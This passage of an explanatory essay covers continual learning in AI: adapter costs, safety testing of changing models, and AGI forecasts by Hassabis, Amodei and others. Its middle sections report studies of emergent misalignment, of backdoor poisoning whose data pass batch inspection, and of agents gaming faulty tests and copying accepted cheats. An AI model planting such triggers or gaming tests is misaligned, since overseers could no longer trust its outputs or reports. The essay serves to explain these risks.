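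Another approach is to train far fewer weights for each user. Sui, Malla and colleagues found in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) that adapters trained separately for different users have a lot in common. Their method, LINEUP, learns a set of shared components, selects among them using a person's history, and trains only eight numbers for that person, compared with 4.19 million weights in each private adapter they tested. LINEUP did better on all 12 measures across six tasks, one of which was predicting the rating a user would give.

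At four bytes each, the eight numbers would take up only 32 gigabytes for a billion users. They are suited to storing tastes and habits, not records. The bookkeeper would still need notes, because the eight numbers hold 256 bits per user, and recording the month in which each of 80 clients' financial years ends takes about 287 bits if every month is equally likely.

Learning also needs its own hardware. In the CLaaS experiment, Fallah and colleagues used one GPU to run the model and another to train it. A company could share the training GPU among many users, but training on each user's conversations would still cost extra.

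### What a safety test covers

In a safety evaluation of a model *f*(*w*, *x*), testers keep the weights *w* fixed and try many inputs *x*, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The results are evidence about those weights. After an update, the results remain useful only to the extent that the model behaves as it did before, and the developers can't be sure of that without more tests.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, OpenAI will update its safety report for a model covered by the European Union's AI Act if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. One example is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. Every six months, OpenAI will also decide whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it may run lighter tests when it releases a new version.

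These rules suit a model that changes a few times a year. If a model changed every day, it would go through about 180 versions between six-monthly decisions. OpenAI could respond sooner to a material change, but it would first have to run tests to detect the change. Even for a fixed model, OpenAI treats the capabilities found in a single round of tests as a minimum, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model.

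Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says its Risk Reports cover the company's models "at the time of publication". In discussing how outside bodies might review developers' safety arguments, it also says that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so not every release would need its own. This could help with continual learning, but the analysis would have to show that the process of updating the model is safe. For instance, the developer might limit how far the weights can move and automatically restore an earlier version if the model fails a test.

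The update process would have to be very reliable. If each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a safeguard, independently of the others, daily updates would have about a 31% chance (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) of causing at least one such failure in a year. At the same rate, if a billion people each had an adapter that was updated once, about a million of them would end up with a broken safeguard, and there would be too many adapters to test by hand.

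### Safety lost through ordinary training

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the problem is real. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, so later training can weaken those refusals just as it can weaken algebra skills. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a series of new tasks weakened both safety behaviour and the ability to follow instructions. They also cite evidence that freezing the layers nearest the input largely prevents the recoverable kind of forgetting.

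In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how two models responded to harmful requests before and after training on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 5.5% of the time before the training and 31.8% after it. For a small Llama 2 model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

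Narrow training can also change a model in ways that are hard to foresee. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to use outdated names for birds in its answers. The model then answered like someone from the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in openly released models. Earlier in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

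A bookkeeper's conversations might contain years of aggressive tax planning, rather than insecure code or outdated bird names. It is hard to predict what else a model would learn from them.

Updates can also improve safety, as when Fallah and colleagues' model learned to keep following its rules under attack. A developer might therefore include safety examples in every update, as a form of replay. This should help with the dangers those examples cover, but the developer would still need to test for others.

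### Poisoned data that pass inspection

A model that learns from its users also learns from those who want to harm it. They might try to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that testing each batch of new data before using it, the obvious defence, can miss this danger.

In their main demonstration, the hidden behaviour was answering in German, which is harmless. A model instructed to use German produced the "poisoned" data, which were 5,000 lists of numbers written in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written in reply to requests with other names or none, the trained model answered in German to 72% of test questions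 that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data help the model to identify the trigger rather than diluting the poison. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears with the task of continuing a list, so the model can link the hidden behaviour to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the hidden behaviour, which makes the name a better predictor of that behaviour than the task. General instruction data, which lack this contrast, had no effect in this experiment.

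A second experiment tested behaviour that matters more for safety, using poisoned examples in which a model gamed the criteria for simple tasks under a special instruction to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced most of the examples with clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate barely changed, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed the increase.

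These experiments used small models and data the researchers had made for the purpose, and nearly all the language-model experiments trained LoRA adapters. The poisoned and clean data were in the same training set. In a system that learns continually, they might arrive weeks apart, and nobody knows whether the effect would still occur with such a gap, although replay would mix the data again.

With personal adapters, a poisoned conversation would mostly harm the account it came from. An update to shared weights could spread the harm to every user, so it needs stricter checks. Those checks have to include testing the model trained on the full data mixture, because inspecting the data in separate batches is not enough.

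### Deleting what a model has learned

Suppose a client leaves and asks the bookkeeper to remove their details. If the assistant keeps them in notes, deleting every copy is enough.

If the assistant has learned the details through training, the company could retrain the model without the client's data, but this could cost millions of dollars for a large shared model. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which train a model further so that it stops giving certain answers. It is hard to tell whether these methods remove the information or only stop the model from producing it.

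In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had apparently unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on other facts from the set, which the models could not have worked out from the retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

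In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned knowledge can come back without new training. They studied unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run.

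This happens because compression rounds the weights. Suppose a compressed weight can only be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears, which can restore what the developers meant to remove. Tran and Yu point out that the same thing can happen to a small adapter when a company merges it into compressed weights. The model can then lose what it learned through the adapter.

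These studies don't rule out reliable unlearning in every case. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned in later training are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. That is encouraging for continual learning, because the model would have learned the client's details after pretraining.

Personal adapters make deletion easier still, because deleting the file removes everything that training put there. To remove only one client's information, the company could train a new adapter on the bookkeeper's remaining conversations. But it would have to keep those conversations, which creates its own privacy risk. CLaaS discards them after a set number of updates.

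LINEUP shows how saving money can make deletion harder. A person's eight numbers are easy to delete, but the method learns its shared components from an earlier group of users. If one of those users asked for deletion, the company would again have to remove what the method learned from that person from weights that everyone uses.

### How stable a frozen model is

The contents of a model's context window keep changing even when its weights are frozen. This challenges the case for frozen weights, which assumes that the model will keep behaving as it did in testing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a change in context can affect a model's behavior.

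Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete as specified, and forbade code written just to pass the test. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. Without any change to the weights, 94% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted by the system also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

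So testing single agents would have given a very misleading picture of the team. But the effect depended on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so other kinds of bad example may spread less easily.

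Vaid's results also suggest that this kind of change is easier to undo than a change to the weights. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no cheats in view, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so clearing the context window removed most of the effect.

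Adding a correction worked less well. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance only cut copying from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. This gives the bookkeeper a reason to delete a wrong note instead of adding a second one that contradicts it.

Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set. If it did, the remedy would depend on where the lesson was stored:

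| Where the learning is | Can a person read it? | Removing one item | Undoing all of it | Who a bad lesson can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Yes | Edit the text | Start a new conversation | One conversation |
| Notes | Yes | Delete every copy | Restore an earlier version or delete the notes | Everyone who shares the notes |
| Personal adapter | No | Retrain the adapter | Delete the file | One user |
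| Shared weights | No | No reliable method short of retraining | Restore an earlier version, losing later lessons too | Every user |

Notes are clearly easier to inspect and undo, but someone who can read a note may still be unable to predict its effect. The record that led 94% of agents to cheat was readable. But because the weights were fixed, Vaid could change one label at a time, run the same model again and find what caused the cheating. An investigator could do the same with a model that keeps learning only if the company had saved the exact version that misbehaved.

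That adds to the case for keeping clients' details in notes and reserving adapters for skills. The company would also need to keep old versions of each adapter in case an update went wrong. With ten versions per user, the 100 petabytes would become 1,000. To save space, *SPRInG* stores only the latest version, so it has no earlier one to restore.

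## Whether it takes a new idea, and how soon

Companies will only have to weigh these costs if somebody finds a method good enough to put into a product. Whether that takes a new idea is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, since a new idea could come next month and scaling up an old one could take ten years of building data centres. During 2026 Hassabis hardly changed his view on whether a new idea is needed, while his date for AGI moved closer.

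### His answers from January to October

In January, when Hassabis leaned towards needing one or two big innovations, he also told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. The same week, he shared a stage at Davos with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the panel, he again says that there may be "one or two missing ingredients", but this time he is talking about the ability to come up with a new scientific question or theory, not about learning.

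In his last answer on that panel, Hassabis responded to a question from the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, about what would have changed by their next meeting. Amodei had said the thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, and added that researchers would have to solve continual learning and world models (models that predict how the world will behave) "if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own".

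That makes continual learning sound like a fallback. He may have meant that a system able to improve itself wouldn't need to learn from use, or that it would work out how to learn from use without human researchers. Only the second reading fits his definition of AGI, which includes every human cognitive capability.

In February he spoke at an AI summit in New Delhi. Business Insider's report, *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas where AGI systems can't…* (2026), lists continual learning as the first of his three gaps, ahead of planning over years and consistency. As an example of inconsistency, he said the same systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if someone worded the question a certain way.

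In April he told Tan that AGI would require continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and better consistency. He said existing techniques might be enough with "incremental innovation", or one or two big ideas might still be missing. In Y Combinator's recording he puts the odds at about 50-50 and says he doesn't think more than two are missing. In January he had said he would "probably" side with those who expect big innovations, so his view moved at most slightly towards scaling.

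The May interviews added little on this question. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a set of Chinese-language notes on his interview with the newsletter The Rundown, lists four gaps: the physics of the world, memory, consistency and continual learning. In September, Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Their opening essay, quoted in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), acknowledges that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but says "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". The institute says its essays are not Google's official view.

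In October Hassabis told *WSJ Magazine* that AGI was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted by Kanchwala. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), he also said that, unlike today's models, AGI would think consistently and propose original ideas.

### Sorting out the forecasts

News reports disagree about what he had predicted before October. Most repeat *WSJ Magazine*'s figure of three to five years. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, dates that figure to the start of the year, but Hassabis was still saying five to ten years in January. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) attributes it to his Stanford conversation, with a margin of error of a year. In the transcript that McDowell introduced, he says "plus or minus a year" about the year 2030. (The automatic transcript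 prints the year as "20, 30".)

At the time, 2029 to 2031 was about two and a half to five and a half years away, so "three to five years" is a reasonable rounding of what he said. Adding another year of error counts the uncertainty twice. Stanford's business school published the conversation on 18 June, but it was recorded earlier, because the interviewer refers to a Google event that took place in May as "earlier this week".

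| When | Where | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | An earlier interview | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | Axios | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kantrowitz's podcast | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| January 2026 | Davos panel | Still about even odds by the end of the decade, but also five to ten years | About 2030, or 2031 to 2036 |
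| April 2026 | Y Combinator | About 2030 | About 2030 |
| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | *WSJ Magazine* | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The December figure comes from 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), which also reviews the later ones.

The two forecasts he gave on the Davos panel conflict if taken literally. A 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half the probability before a five-to-ten-year window opens. He probably uses "five to ten years" loosely.

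How far his forecast moved therefore depends on which earlier forecast one starts from. The middle of "five to ten years" in January 2026 is mid-2033, and the middle of "two to three years" in October 2026 is spring 2029, so he moved his forecast about four years earlier. Compared with his date of 2030, the October forecast is only about a year earlier. His range from January 2025 overlaps with the October 2026 one. He moved his forecast later and then earlier again, so it is misleading to describe it as steadily shrinking.

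### A shorter forecast with the same gaps

Still, his predicted date for AGI moved closer during 2026, although neither he nor Google DeepMind has announced a solution to continual learning. Progress in agents and tool use seems to be the main reason. At Stanford he said that both had become "genuinely useful" that year, and that several things he had expected later were already coming together. 24matins also connects his growing confidence to agents, and reports that he has deliberately adopted a more urgent tone so that governments and economists will take AGI seriously. That doesn't make the forecast insincere, but it is a reason not to read too much into small changes in it.

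He has also underestimated the speed of AI progress at least once. In April he thought AI might be "a couple of years" from proving something like the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude did it in less than seven months. But he had already said at Davos that mathematics and coding were easier to automate than natural science because the answers can be checked, so we can infer less from this error about how long continual learning will take.

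Expecting AGI in two or three years is hard to justify when some of its ingredients are missing. Hassabis is not sure how many are missing, and researchers have worked for decades on the ones he names without solving them. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and researchers were already publishing on planning at several levels of detail in the early 1990s. AI researchers have also been overconfident before. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on such problems in one summer.

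One way to test the forecast is to estimate the chance of each missing advance separately. Suppose AGI needs four advances, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If they were independent, the chance of getting all four by then would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they all arrived or failed together, it would be 80%. The answer lies somewhere between the two, because continual learning and better memory overlap, and anything that speeds up research in general would help with all four.

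His own odds also leave room for a short forecast. Let *s* be the chance that existing methods are enough, and suppose that in that case AGI arrives within three years. Let *q* be the chance that, if big ideas are missing, researchers find them and put them to use within the same three years. Then

chance of AGI within three years = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

With April's 50-50 estimate, this is at least 50% even if *q* is zero. If January's "probably" means a 70% chance that big ideas are missing, *s* is 30%, and *q* has to be at least 29% to reach even odds. So it is consistent to say that the problem is unsolved and that AGI is near.

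The weak point is the assumption that scaling, if it works at all, works that fast. Some evidence supports it. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a small model but better on larger ones, larger models took longer to lose their plasticity, and a stronger Claude model benefited more from its own notes. But these experiments were short, and none showed a model learning a job over months.

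### Research done by AI

The best reply to the objection is that if AI does much of the work, the next decade's worth of research could take less than ten years, and problems that have been open since 1989 could be solved quickly.

Early evidence for this came mostly from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and people can misjudge their own productivity. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a conversation from February 2026, Patel brought up a 2025 study in which experienced developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, but he put the total speed-up from coding models at only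 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

It has grown since then. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February and 26% by August. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Those are the company's own figures, but in November METR, an independent evaluator, reached a similar conclusion from internal data. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that development was twice as fast as the year before. METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* specifies that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably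 came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this.

A doubling matters a lot if AGI is waiting for ideas. Suppose that ideas of the right size turn up at random, on average once every five years:

- at the normal pace, the chance of at least one in three years is 45%, and of at least two is 12%;
- at twice the pace, the chances are 70% and 34%.

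The five-year average is invented, and a big idea might be about a different problem. But the calculation shows why Hassabis's "one or two" leaves the timing so uncertain. Even if research went twice as fast, a three-year forecast would probably be wrong if two new ideas were needed.

AI also can't speed up every part of research equally. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts that don't speed up limit the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole project goes

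1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

times as fast. Doing half the work ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of only 1.8. Hassabis made a related point at Davos: robots, physical experiments and problems whose answers are slow to check could all limit how fast self-improvement goes.

Some research on continual learning is well suited to automation. An AI agent can train a small model on a few tasks in a row, measure how much it forgets, and try thousands of variations overnight. But testing whether an assistant is still learning after a year with a bookkeeper takes a year. Researchers could simulate that year, but a simulation would leave out much of what makes the job hard to learn.

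### Amodei's case that existing methods may be enough

Amodei doubts that continual learning is a barrier. He told Patel that two things that already work might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". One is broad training, which gives a model more knowledge than any person has. The other is in-context learning, which he described as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. If they weren't quite enough, he thought they would still get most of the way there and bring in trillions of dollars.

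Patel raised with Amodei his objection about training models on particular office tasks, and Amodei answered that nobody was trying to cover every skill. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised badly, and they improved when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expected reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks to bring the same improvement.

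He did admit it was a puzzle that models need trillions of tokens when no person sees trillions of words. His answer was that a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts with random weights, so training has to do some of what evolution did for the child and isn't really equivalent to a person's education. If he is right, slow training doesn't show that a trained model has to be slow at learning a new job.

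Patel then asked about his own video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei imagined an AI that would go through all the past interviews, edits and viewers' comments, question the staff and then do the job. It would read in a short time what a person picks up in six months. He pointed to programming, where a model reads a company's code instead of spending months getting to know it. Patel replied that code is a special case because it serves as a written memory of the job. Similarly, an assistant could read every ledger in the bookkeeper's office before it started, but it would miss any reasons that nobody had recorded.

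In-context learning also needs a long context window. Amodei said that a million tokens could be "days" of human learning. If it is one working week, six months on the job would take 26 million tokens, and a model with full attention would need 26², or 676, times as many comparisons between tokens as for a million. He called lengthening the window an engineering problem, and said that quality drops in long windows when companies train models on shorter ones. Models have since become much better at using a million tokens, so he has been right about quality so far. He has not yet been right about length, because the main products' windows have stayed at about that size.

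Amodei was nevertheless more optimistic than Hassabis about solving continual learning. He said Anthropic was working on it and had a "good chance" of succeeding within one to two years, or by February 2028. He guessed that an AI as good as an editor with six months' experience was one to three years away. He was raising money for Anthropic at the time, and the company sells frozen models, so it would benefit if they were enough.

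In another interview that month, he gave a possible reason not to solve continual learning. Agents with fixed weights stay the same however many people use them, which makes it easier to keep their behaviour in line with human values. He suggested that countries might one day agree to make AI safer by not letting it learn continually. Such an agreement would rule out AGI as Hassabis defines it, and he was sceptical that the agreement would work.

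### OpenAI's claim to have arrived

Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, whose weights don't change while people use it. If he was right, AGI doesn't require continual learning. But he was launching the model at the time, and Legg told the *Financial Times* soon afterwards that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that superintelligence might be less than ten years away, and he and Sam Altman set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. They are counting on the kind of self-improvement that Hassabis says might make separate work on continual learning unnecessary.

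Hassabis has suggested judging such claims by what companies do. In January he told Kantrowitz that it was reasonable to ask why OpenAI would bother with advertising if AGI was close. Patel similarly asked Amodei why he wouldn't buy far more computing power if the geniuses were a year or two away. Amodei answered that the technology could arrive on time and the revenue several years later. That is a good answer, and it also applies to OpenAI, which would still have to pay for its data centres in the meantime even if it expected AGI soon.

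### Sutskever and LeCun

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks learning on the job is central. In a conversation with Patel in November 2025, he argued that even people don't fit the idea of AGI as a finished mind that can already do every job, because they know relatively little and rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing a system more like a bright, eager 15-year-old, which would learn each job by doing it. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away, because today's models generalise much worse than people do.

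He also said that the age of scaling was ending and an age of research was beginning again. Hassabis disagreed in a Bloomberg interview in January, saying "we never left the age of research", according to *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Each was describing his own company's strategy. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars for research without a product to sell, while Google can afford to pursue both scaling and new ideas.

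Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts the foundation they are all building on. Fortune (2026) found "a clear contrast" at Davos between AI leaders' views of how close current models were to human intelligence, with LeCun at the sceptical end. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because people already have a model of how the world works, which they use to predict what will happen. He wants machines to learn such models mainly from observation, and thinks predicting text won't produce them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build such models, so he too has a commercial interest in being right.

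In one of his arguments, a model has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake with each token, so the chance that an answer of *n* tokens has no such mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right only 37% of the time, and much longer ones almost never are. But this assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. The Riemann proof is far longer than 1,000 tokens, and Claude could fix errors along the way because Lean detected them. The argument is more worrying for work without that kind of check, such as writing letters to clients for a year unsupervised.

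Hassabis called LeCun's "dead end" view clearly wrong in the Bloomberg interview, but both think AGI will need world models. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a system needs them to plan over years, and he counts Google's video generator, Veo, as a step towards one. He and LeCun disagree about whether to build world models onto systems like Gemini or to start again. If LeCun is right, adding continual learning to a language model won't turn it into an AGI. It could still make the model a better assistant, because tasks like finding a wrong entry in a ledger don't require much knowledge of how objects move.
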